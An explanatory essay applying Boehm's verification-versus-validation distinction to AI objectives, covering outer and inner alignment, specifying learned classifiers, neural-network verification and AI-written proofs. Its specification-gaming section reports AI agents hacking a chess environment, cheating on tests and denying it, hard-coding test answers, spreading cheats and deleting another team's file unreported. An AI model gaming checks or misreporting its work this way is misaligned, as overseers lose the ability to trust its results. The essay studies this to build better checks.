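# Verification and validation of AI objectives: Boehm's distinction between building the system right and building the right system

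## The two questions and what they ask of an AI system

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers make on a system before people rely on it. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, a checkable description of how the system should behave. Validation means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the need, which is what the people affected by the system want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. Both terms come from software and systems engineering, and the software engineer Barry Boehm gave the distinction its best-known wording. AI safety researchers now apply both checks to systems that learn their behaviour from data.

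A system can be well built and still fail the people who use it. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering – As It Is*, described an order-processing project whose programmers did excellent work by the standards of the day. They programmed top-down, starting from a definition of the whole system and deriving each smaller part from the one above, but nobody had put enough effort into that initial definition. The finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced.

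Boehm later put the difference as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The order-processing team could answer yes to the first question but not to the second.

### Boehm's texts

Boehm's *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) addressed the subject at a European computing conference. His textbook *Software Engineering Economics* came out in 1981, followed by an article in *IEEE Software* in 1984. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the 1984 article with the two questions, so 1984 is the safest date for the wording, though the idea is clearly older.

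The same article's formal definitions are narrower than the questions. UC Irvine's lecture slides, *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), reproduce them. Verification means determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation means evaluating the finished software for compliance with its requirements. An engineer following these definitions could pass a program that complied perfectly with a bad requirements document. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, used nearly the same definitions and warned students that the terminology was "often confusing and conflicting". The National Academies trace the terms to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and *valere*, to be worth something, which are a better guide to the broad sense.

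In *Software Engineering – As It Is*, Boehm argued that engineers who correctly implement whatever specifications they are given have not met their full responsibility. They must also help develop an appropriate specification and make sure that the result is useful to people.

Boehm thought that developers could not, in general, do all that work first, freeze the specification, and treat the rest as a programming problem, because requirements change. At IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation, which produced roughly a million instructions a year, the average project saw a 25% change in requirements during development, even though IBM had set those requirements itself rather than taking them from outside customers. Shipping a rough first version and tuning it afterwards was also a problem, because users invent workarounds for a bad system, and the workarounds are then very hard to change.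 Some medical information systems were so far from what doctors would accept that tuning could not fix them, and their owners scrapped them.

Boehm later made "perform continuous validation" a principle in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983), advising developers to check early and keep checking. He argued that large projects have more requirements and design errors than coding errors, and that every error costs more to fix the later it is found. He was using "validation" loosely there, to mean catching errors of every kind, and so did not keep to his own distinction.

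### A more exact version

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on requirements engineering (the study of how to find out and write down what a system should do), supplied a formula that makes the distinction much sharper. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out as:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which states the effect the system should have in the world. S is the specification. D is the set of domain assumptions, the claims about the world that must be true for a system that meets the specification to fulfil the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so if D is true and the system behaves as S describes, R must hold.

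The slides from UC Irvine include an example that fits the formula well. The requirements are that a train's doors must stay closed while the train is operating and must open when it has stopped. The slides also give checkable criteria for the door controller, which can serve as S: at a ground speed of 1 mph or more the doors lock and stay closed, and at 0 mph they open. Verification is then a fairly narrow job. An engineer feeds speed readings to the controller, or studies its code, and confirms that it locks and opens the doors at the specified speeds.

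Validation involves three further checks, and even this tiny example can fail all of them:

- **Is D true?** The controller acts on a speed reading, so the argument depends on the reading matching the train's real speed. If the sensor counts wheel turns and the wheels lock and slide on a wet rail, the reading is zero while the train is still moving.
- **Do D and S together entail R?** The criteria cover nothing between 0 and 1 mph. A controller could leave the doors open on a slowly creeping train and still meet S.
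- **Does R state the need?** A train that halts in a tunnel has stopped, so R calls for open doors. Passengers want doors that open at platforms.

False domain assumptions cause problems in real projects. Boehm mentioned a second project, a well-structured real-time system that could not handle its user's actual workload. An early study of that workload would have exposed the problem before anyone wrote the code.

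Verification can be a matter of logic because a program is written in a formal language with fixed rules. If S is equally precise, someone could in principle prove that the program satisfies S. Whether D and S together entail R can also be a matter of logic, once all three are written precisely enough. But no proof can settle whether the rails get wet or what passengers want, so someone has to look at the trains and ask the passengers. Because D and R are about the real world, Berry concludes that the truth of the whole formula is empirical. Collofello made the related point that a proof of correctness shows only that one description of a product is equivalent to another, which doesn't help if the specification fails to reflect what the user expects.

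Nobody can write a usable description that picks out all and only the images containing a stop sign, so developers specify a learned classifier by choosing measures and acceptable values for them. They also rely on training data, which Berry counts as part of S. Because data is a record of the world, even the truth of S becomes an empirical question for a learned system, and verification is no longer purely logical.

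Berry's worked example shows how much depends on context. A classifier sorts 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, of which 190 contain one. Its recall (the share of the real signs that it found) is 190/200, or 95%. Its precision (the share of returned images that are correct) is 190/400, or 47.5%. If the images are being collected to train another system, the low precision does little harm, because people can remove the 210 mistakes by hand and have only 400 images to check instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to remove the mistakes. The car would keep braking for signs that are not there, and surprised drivers would run into the back of it. The scores are the same in both settings, so only someone who knows what the outputs are for can judge whether they are good enough.

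### How AI safety took over the pair

Long before AI safety was a field, AI researchers building knowledge-based systems used Boehm's questions to distinguish verification from validation. These systems reason from stored facts and rules, often taken from human experts. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods*, which comes from the literature on these systems, credits Boehm and contrasts users' *specified* requirements with their *actual* requirements.

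Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) brought the distinction into AI safety in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They listed four areas of research on robust AI. Verification is how to prove that a system satisfies certain formal properties. What they called "validity" is how to ensure that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences. Security is how to prevent manipulation by outsiders, and control is how to keep humans able to correct a running system.

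A verification theorem, they wrote, has the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A verified agent can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or because the agent may satisfy ψ while behaving in ways people find highly undesirable. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could maximise the dirt it collects by dumping its load and cleaning it up again. Verification cannot solve this problem, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" against which to check ψ.

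This is close to the Zave–Jackson formula, with φ in place of D, but the boundary between verification and validation is slightly different. Russell and colleagues include the assumptions in the theorem, so showing that a design plus its assumptions yields the requirement counts as verification. The three-part list above puts that step under validation, but the label matters little as long as someone does the step.

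By 2025 the vocabulary had settled closer to engineers' usage. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) synthesised research priorities with comments from participants in an international AI safety conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries. Russell and Tegmark were both on the planning committee. The paper defines verification as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, which is much looser than proof and probably more realistic for current systems. It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society".

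The "or" in that definition matters because a user may want flattery and a developer may want the user to come back tomorrow, while society may want neither. Song and colleagues call disagreement over how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though they think institutions such as voting suggest acceptable ways to manage it. Verification doesn't have this difficulty because there is only one specification to check against. Anyone who reports that a system has passed validation ought to say whose needs they checked.

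The meanings of "validity" and "validation" also vary between sources. In the *Singapore Consensus*, "validity" refers to how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, which is not what Russell and colleagues meant by the word. In machine learning, "validation" means holding back part of the data from training and using it to tune settings and compare versions of a model. A high score on the held-out data is evidence that the model has learned the pattern in the labels, but the score will be just as high if the labels record the wrong thing.

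### From need to trained behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer reads the specification and writes code to match. A learned system is instead trained to do well on a reward, loss or grader. This training objective stands in for the specification because a training algorithm needs a score it can compute. Errors can therefore enter when developers turn the need into a specification, when they turn the specification into a training objective, and when training on that objective produces the system's behaviour.

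AI safety researchers have their own names for two of these breaks. LessWrong's *Outer Alignment* defines outer alignment as the match between the specified loss function and the goal its designers intended. Inner alignment concerns whether developers can reliably aim a system at any objective at all, or, put in terms of the result, whether the trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. The rough correspondence is:

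| Comparison | Name of the check or property |
|---|---|
| Specification against need | Validation |
| Training objective against what designers want | Outer alignment |
| What the system pursues against the training objective | Inner alignment |
| Trained behaviour against specification | Verification |
| Trained behaviour against need | Validation of the finished system |

Treating outer alignment as validation and inner alignment as verification is a helpful first approximation, but it is wrong in a few places.

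Outer alignment concerns what the designers intend, while validation concerns what everyone affected by the system needs. Designers who misunderstand their users can write an objective that captures their own intention exactly, train a system that pursues it faithfully, and still end up with a system that doesn't meet the users' needs.

Verification compares behaviour with the specification, not with the training objective, so which check a system fails depends on what the specification says. Song and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is trained to say things users approve of and learns to pander to each user's opinions. If the specification called for accurate answers, the chatbot fails verification, and the cause is an outer alignment problem, since approval was a poor stand-in for accuracy. If the specification called only for answers that users approve of, the chatbot passes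 verification but fails validation.

Optimisation causes the biggest misfit between Boehm's distinction and AI systems. When a programmer works from a flawed specification, the flaws stay in the program until a user runs into them. Training, however, repeatedly pushes the system towards whatever raises the score. If an unintended behaviour also scores well and is easier to reach than the intended one, training will tend to produce it. This is called specification gaming, and one documented system wrote "let's hack" while finding ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. It is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It follows, according to LessWrong, that a goal that looks well specified to people can still have unforeseen bad effects under enough optimisation pressure. So a careful reading of a training objective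 is weaker evidence than a careful reading of a specification for human programmers, and an objective that worked for a weak system may need validating again for a stronger one.

The alignment terms are not perfectly precise either. According to LessWrong, inner and outer failures can occur together, and even experienced researchers often cannot tell them apart.

### Whether practitioners need the distinction

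Some engineers who know the distinction well think that practitioners should learn it and then forget it. They see the techniques as a set of tools, each suited to a different kind of question about the software, and the skill as knowing which to use and when. The definitions also depend heavily on having a specification. Scientists build climate models by repeated refinement and never write a detailed specification, so asking whether a model meets its specification is of little use. Large language models are similar. Their developers may publish a policy for how a model should behave but cannot describe its behaviour in full.

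Verification and validation can use the same tools, as the objection says, but verification compares the results with a document, while validation compares them with people's needs. In red-teaming, for example, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If they get a model to give an answer that its written policy forbids, they have found a verification failure, and the developers need to fix the model. If the model follows the policy exactly and someone would still come to harm, they have found a validation failure, and retraining the model to follow the policy more closely would make things worse.

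Some evidence suggests that when engineers blur the two questions, they neglect validation. In *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, Armstrong (2011) reported hearing organisations say during appraisals that they did not do validation because the customer did. When he asked students to name validation risks, they mostly listed ways of missing the technical specification, and their remedies were mostly extra testing against it. Few suggested visiting the site or putting a prototype in front of users. These are one instructor's impressions, not measured results. Armstrong suspected that engineers naturally focus on the target in front of them, the specification, and he expected this to lead to products that do not work in the real world.

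## Writing an objective and checking that it is the right one

Someone has to write an objective before anyone can validate it, and writing one for a learned system is surprisingly hard. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products around learned models, compares two software functions. The first computes tax deductions, and a programmer can implement it from its description, which cites the relevant part of the tax code. The second transcribes the speech in an audio file. Its description gives its purpose but no way to tell when a transcript is good enough.

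Kästner argues that developers use machine learning precisely because they cannot write the rules. Suppose someone defines a stop sign as a red octagon with the word STOP on it. That rule would miss a faded sign behind a branch and accept a picture of a sign on a T-shirt. Developers could keep revising the rule, but each revision would run into another exception.

The standard of correctness is also different for a learned classifier. A calendar program that gets even one date wrong has a bug, whereas developers of a classifier expect some wrong answers. Their specification has to state which errors are tolerable and how many, and that depends on what people will do with the output.

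### Measures, acceptable values and context

Besides measures and their acceptable values, Berry concludes, the specification of a learned system must include the facts about its use that justify those values. Without them, nobody could tell why the stop-sign classifier's low precision was fine for collecting training images and not for braking a car. Berry also measures how much searching the classifier saves the people collecting images, who receive 400 images instead of 1,000:

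1 − 400/1,000 = 60%

Berry suggests basing the acceptable values on human performance. Experts sort a set of images by hand to produce a reference set, and their average recall and precision against it become the thresholds. The classifier in the car must match or exceed human performance on both. The classifier that collects images must exceed human recall once reviewers have checked its output, and the checking must take less time than doing the whole job by hand.

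The classifier's low precision is fine for collecting images, because reviewers can remove the 210 wrong ones, but its recall may not be. Reviewers never see the 10 signs that the classifier missed, so recall stays at 95%. Berry guesses that people would achieve about 99% recall on this task, but nobody in the example has measured it, and Berry says that someone should. If the guess is right, the classifier falls short even for collecting images, but it passes if tired people searching 1,000 images find only 93% of the signs.

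Berry also reasons that a car which matches human recall and precision will have no more accidents than a human driver. That doesn't quite follow, because an average doesn't show which signs the car misses. Of two cars that each miss 1% of signs, one might miss them at random while the other misses every sign with a sticker on it, and so fails to stop at the same junction every morning. In the lecture slides *Model Quality 2*, Kästner recommends separate tests for important groups of inputs. The slides cite a 2020 *New York Times* report that speech recognition systems misidentified 35% of words from Black speakers and did much better with white speakers. A specification that sets acceptable values for each group would expose such a difference, which a single overall value could hide.

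### Training data as a statement of requirements

In a 2020 essay, *Machine Learning Is Requirements Engineering*, Kästner argued that choosing training data is more like working out requirements than programming. In an ordinary project, people decide what a program should do, write it down and hand it to a programmer. In machine learning, examples replace the written description and the training algorithm replaces the programmer. In Berry's summary of the argument, checking with the customer that the examples produce the right behaviour is validation.

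A model's mistakes may therefore be failures of validation. El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) conclude in the seminar presentation *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* that if the implementation is correct and the result is still wrong, the developers may have the wrong model. Kästner gives an example from ordinary software. A function that correctly computes the next day in the Gregorian calendar passes every test but is useless to a customer who needed the Hebrew calendar.

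A pedestrian detector trained only on images of people walking could fail in the same way, by missing a wheelchair user. The training algorithm learned what the data contained, so more training on the same data would not help. If the developers test the detector on a random slice of the original data, the score will look excellent because the slice has no wheelchair users either. Someone has to check whether the data covers everyone who uses the road.

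*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the specification of the test data as the requirement, and the training data as a design that developers build to do well on the test. If the test data includes wheelchair users and the detector misses them, the detector has failed verification. A practical advantage is that someone must decide deliberately what belongs in the test data, instead of splitting one data set in two. But whichever data set serves as the specification, someone still has to validate it by comparing it with what the system is needed to do.

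Kästner's argument should not be applied to every mistake. If a detector misses a kind of pedestrian that appears thousands of times in its training data, the data probably described the task well enough and the model failed to learn it. The developers should then check the model and the training process before they go back to the people on the road.

### Validating an objective before and during training

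Kang and Kästner (2023), in *Gathering Requirements*, teach the same loop for ordinary and learned systems. Developers state the effect they want in the world, list their assumptions, write a specification, check whether the assumptions and the specification together produce the effect, and start again if they don't. This loop turns the Zave–Jackson formula into a procedure. A learned system needs some extra work, because training will exploit gaps that a human programmer would have avoided. One of their class exercises, a smartwatch that detects falls and calls for help, illustrates the whole process.

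To learn what people need from the system, developers first list everyone who has an interest in it, including people who will never buy it. For the watch, this includes the wearer, the family, and the emergency dispatchers who will answer the false alarms. Developers can interview these people, watch them at work, or run a "Wizard of Oz" trial, in which a person secretly plays the part of the model. For example, a nurse could watch the sensor readings and decide when to call for help. Before the developers pay for any training, such a trial can reveal that they misunderstood the problem.

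Elicitation misses needs that people cannot yet describe. Kang and Kästner warn that customers often don't know what they want until they see it, and that they change their minds. Elicitation also uncovers disagreements without settling them. The wearer may hate false alarms, a daughter may want every possible fall reported, and the dispatchers may want fewer calls than either would accept. No balance of recall and precision satisfies all three, so someone has to choose. Kang and Kästner advise developers to record the decision and the reasons for it, which at least lets the dispatchers see whose preferences were chosen over theirs.

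**Listing the domain assumptions.** The sliding wheels in the earlier train-door example resemble a real case that Kang and Kästner use in teaching, the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904. The aircraft's software allowed reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, only if sensors detected enough weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The designers assumed that at least one of these conditions would be true whenever the plane was on the ground. But the wheels failed to turn on a wet runway, so the software, working as specified, overrode the pilot, and the plane ran off the end.

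For a learned system, the list should include the assumption that the training data is accurate and representative of the world. The watch's developers should add that people wear it at night and that elderly people fall in the same way as the volunteers who supplied the data. By writing assumptions down, developers can spot those that look doubtful on reading, but not those so familiar that nobody thinks to write them or those that become false later. People's habits change, and attackers may break an assumption on purpose. A system can also change its own surroundings, as when predictive policing sends officers to a district and they record more crime there. Developers therefore have to keep checking after release that the listed assumptions still hold.

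**Developers can search for unwanted behaviour that scores well.** Before training, they can ask what the easiest way to get a high score would be. If a fall-detecting watch earns points for every fall it detects and loses none for false alarms, it can get full marks by calling an ambulance at any downward movement, including when the wearer sits down. During training, the highest-scoring runs are worth reading most closely, since an exploit is more likely to turn up there than in a random sample.

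Developers can also plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable exploits to a well-known set of coding and computer-terminal tasks, so that software can tell whether an agent used them. Human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting exploits. The method reliably counts uses of the planted exploits, though an agent may well find others. Efroni also tested whether prompt instructions prevent exploits they don't anticipate, which is closer to developers' actual situation.

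Many models can reach the same accuracy on held-out data, and some of them rely on shortcuts that fail elsewhere. Kästner suggests testing separately for each ability a model should have. For a system that judges whether a film review is favourable, developers can use a template to generate hundreds of sentences containing negation, and check whether the system classifies "I didn't love the film" as favourable. Each test is a partial specification of what the system should do. Such testing will miss any ability that nobody thought to test, and any exploit that the current model is too weak to find.

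**Developers can compare scores with independent human judgement.** People who have not seen the scores rate a sample of the system's outputs, and the developers look for cases where the score is high and the rating is low. This can catch a flaw in the objective that nobody predicted, because a reviewer can recognise a bad result without having imagined it beforehand. The reviewers should not be the people who labelled the training data, or they will repeat their own mistakes. Even independent reviewers will miss some errors, such as a subtle flaw in a long program, and they may reward an answer that flatters them. If families love the watch and dispatchers hate it, the average rating will look acceptable, so developers should report the ratings for each group.

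In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) propose using failures to explore alternative requirements, and tracing each change through the requirements for the data, the model and the whole system. They demonstrate this on an example from autonomous driving, which is not much evidence that it works in general, but the idea seems right. Revising an objective to fix known gaps can easily create new ones. For example, if developers heavily penalize a watch's false alarms, it may learn to stay silent whenever it is unsure. Developers therefore need to search the revised objective for gaps in the same way they searched the original.

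### Specification gaming in practice

A single case of specification gaming is enough to show that a system can get a high score without producing the intended result.

An early case with language models comes from a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts how the researchers told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine the models could not beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Ward thinks nothing malfunctioned, because the models pursued the objective they were given. That is true if the objective was a winning position in a file, but much less clear if it was to win at chess, which most people would take to mean winning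 by legal moves.

By 2026 the behaviour was common in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It used an AI monitor to read the records of each run, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, has found agents solving test tasks with information they would not have had in the realistic setting the test was meant to imitate, which a grader that checks only the final answer cannot detect.

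The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
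| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little. The difference between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

These numbers complicate the idea that gaming reveals a gap in the objective, because all the models faced the same scenarios with the same loopholes, yet one cheated nearly eighty times as often as another. A loophole makes cheating possible, but the rate of cheating depends heavily on the model. A low rate is therefore good news about GPT-6.2 Astra but almost no evidence about the objective. The loopholes are still there, and a developer who switches to a cheaper model may find that it exploits them.

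Reports from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The largest category, overeagerness, has 1,566 reports. Nobody has verified the incidents or knows how many uneventful runs went unreported, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often these behaviours occur.

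### Which document is the specification?

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that returns the day after a given date, and an automatic grader tests it on five dates. The agent writes a function that stores the five expected answers and returns them. The function passes every test but would be wrong on almost any other date.

As with the chatbot that panders to its users, the diagnosis depends on what counts as the specification. If it is the set of tests, the function passes verification, and the developers should write better tests. If it is the user's written request, the function fails verification, and the agent's behaviour needs correcting as well. If the developers had used those five tests as a training objective, the mismatch would also be an outer alignment problem. If the user wanted the Hebrew calendar but forgot to mention it, a function that handles Gregorian dates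 correctly would satisfy both the tests and the request but still fail validation.

Real instructions can further blur the difference between meeting the specification and doing what is wanted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of AI agents that shared a record of their work. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. It is a weak defence of these agents to argue that the instruction made the tests the specification, because they were told only what would be accepted, not what was wanted.

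Better tests may not be enough to stop cheating once agents have seen a cheat. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. So developers who find a cheat should repair the grader and keep other agents from seeing the cheat.

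It helps to decide before testing which document takes priority. The AI Security Institute does this by counting behaviour as cheating only when a model leaves the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. This makes cheating a verification failure, which a monitor can check for. However, a harmful action within the task's scope doesn't count as cheating if no rule forbids it.

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when they assemble software. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If its instructions protected files in use, it failed verification. If they didn't, it did what it was asked, and the people who wrote the instructions had forgotten to consult the other team.

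## Checking that the system meets its specification

Developers can check a system against its specification by testing or by formal verification. Testing means running the system on some inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set.

The train-door controller must lock the doors at any speed reading of 1 mph or more. Suppose its programmer stores the reading in a single byte that holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. At 128 mph the stored value wraps round to −128, which is less than 1, so the doors unlock. Tests at 5, 50 and 100 mph would all pass, but anyone trying to prove that the doors lock at every reading of 1 mph or more would find the bug, because the claim is false at 128 mph.

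Testers can rarely try every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ of them, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need over 580 years to try them all. Collofello adds that testers need an "oracle", a way to know the correct output for each input they try. In early studies that Boehm cites, researchers applied several methods to programs containing 28 errors. The best method, which tests the different paths through the code, found 18.

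Tests support statistical conclusions. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use produce no failures, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That is probably fine for sorting film reviews, but much less reassuring for a system that handles a million requests a day, because it could still fail hundreds of times. The result also gives almost no protection against attackers, who do not choose their inputs at random.

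### Proving a property of a neural network

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a classifier is local robustness: every input within distance ε of x receives the same classification as x. If distance means the largest change to any single input value, the condition is:

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

A tiny network is enough to show how a proof works. It has two inputs, two hidden values and one output:

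h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 + 2h2

The max(0, ·) operation, called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the network classifies an input as a stop sign whenever y > 0.5. At x = (1.0, 0.5), both hidden values are 0.5, so y = 1.5 and the network classifies the input as a stop sign. Proving local robustness at this input with ε = 0.1 means showing that y stays above 0.5 for every x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and every x2 in [0.4, 0.6].

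Interval bounds do this without trying any individual points:

- x1 − x2 is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h1 lies in [0.3, 0.7].
- x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7, so h2 also lies in [0.3, 0.7].
- y is therefore at least 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9 and at most 0.7 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.1.

Since 0.9 is greater than 0.5, the property holds for the whole region.

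The exact range of y is narrower. Both hidden values are positive throughout the region, so y = 3x1 + x2 − 2, which runs from 1.1 to 1.9. The interval method is sound, meaning the computed range always contains the true one, but it is loose because it takes the minimum of h1 at x2 = 0.6 and the minimum of h2 at x2 = 0.4, and x2 cannot be both at once.

Loose bounds can make a verifier fail to prove a true property. If the specification required y ≥ 1, the lower bound of 0.9 would not be enough to prove it. One remedy is to split the region. With x2 in [0.4, 0.5], the same arithmetic gives y ≥ 1.0, and with x2 in [0.5, 0.6], it gives y ≥ 1.1, so the property holds over the whole region. Splitting takes time, though, and a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

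This proof does not show that 0.5 was the right threshold or that the input ranges cover the changes that happen on real roads. For example, a small ε allows every pixel to change by a little, so the range does not cover a sticker that changes a few pixels by a lot. Local robustness also requires only that nearby inputs get the same answer as x, so if the network mistakes x for a speed-limit sign, the proof guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every nearby input. Developers also prove robustness around particular images, so they still rely on a sample, even though each proof covers infinitely many inputs.

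### What network verifiers can handle

Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. When a verifier cannot tell which, it may have to consider both cases, so n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects theoretical results on the difficulty of verification. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For one theoretical type of transformer, the architecture behind large language models, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For sufficiently expressive programs in general, verification is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that particular networks may be much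 easier to verify.

In the classic demonstration, Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex in 2017 and applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype used 45 small networks with 300 ReLUs each. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in a network was impractical, so Reluplex considered a ReLU's two cases separately only when necessary. Among other things, the researchers proved that most of the networks would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. For some other properties, the tool found counterexamples or ran out of time.

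Since 2020, research groups have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. Instead of intervals, it tracks linear formulas in the inputs, like the formula 3x1 + x2 − 2 that gave the exact answer above. It also splits the cases that remain undecided. The competition's networks range from ACAS Xu to image classifiers with millions of parameters.

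Large language models are far bigger than that, but the main obstacle may be writing the specification. A verifier needs the property as a precise condition on inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to write "gives no harmful advice" in that form.

### AI-written proofs about software

Conventional software is easier to verify because programmers can often state exactly what a piece of code must do or must never do. The main obstacle to formal verification was the cost of the proofs, which AI has quickly reduced. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a model can be useful for writing proofs even if it makes things up. A small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the model then tries again. Because the checker does this, nobody has to trust the model or read the proofs it writes.

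Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project built on tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service checks these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. As *Pre-QED* (2026) explains, the researchers' pipeline turns each fuzz test into a theorem:

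1. It compiles the library and its fuzz test into one program, adding checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. It combines the program with a formal model of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs programs.
3. It generates the statement to prove, which is in essence that the test always passes. No human writes any part of this specification.
4. Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.

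According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. They cover 239 entry points, where the fuzz tests call into the libraries, and apply to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on the modelled processor and operating system.

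This is still far more than fuzzing can establish. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. Claude patched bugs it found along the way, so in those cases the guarantee applies only to the patched code.

*Pre-QED* also notes that each proof covers only one way of using a library, and can hold while the library is still buggy. The theorem doesn't cover an application that calls the same functions in a different order. It also doesn't cover most logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that breaks a program's implicit rules. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a decompression library that always returned the wrong text could still satisfy a theorem that it never crashes.

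Ruling out wrong answers requires a specification of the right ones. Most programs don't have one, but the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, has a published standard to follow, RFC 1950. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the implementation follows this standard.

### What a proof takes on trust

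According to OpenNET, the no-crash proofs come to about 180 million lines. Their length is not a problem because a program checks them, but people still have to get the theorem and the model of the machine right. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) is unusually clear about this. Its researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof ran to about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of code. The researchers did not inspect it, but they had to trust Rocq, their model of the hardware, and that the final theorem was meaningful. That theorem is a precise statement, not a general claim that xv6 is free of bugs.

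If researchers verify the compiled program rather than its source code, they don't have to trust the compiler to have translated the code correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working directly on compiled programs for x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers.

Testing can check some of what a proof does not cover. *Keel* (2026) presents a formally verified proof checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its developers still ran about 64 million fuzzing cases to check what is in effect a domain assumption, that real compiled code on real memory behaves as the formal model describes. They explain that fuzzing tests this assumption but adds nothing to a proof.

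### When AI writes the specification too

If AI can write proofs, developers will be tempted to let it write the specifications too. The model might then write a specification that matches flawed code and prove that the code meets that specification.

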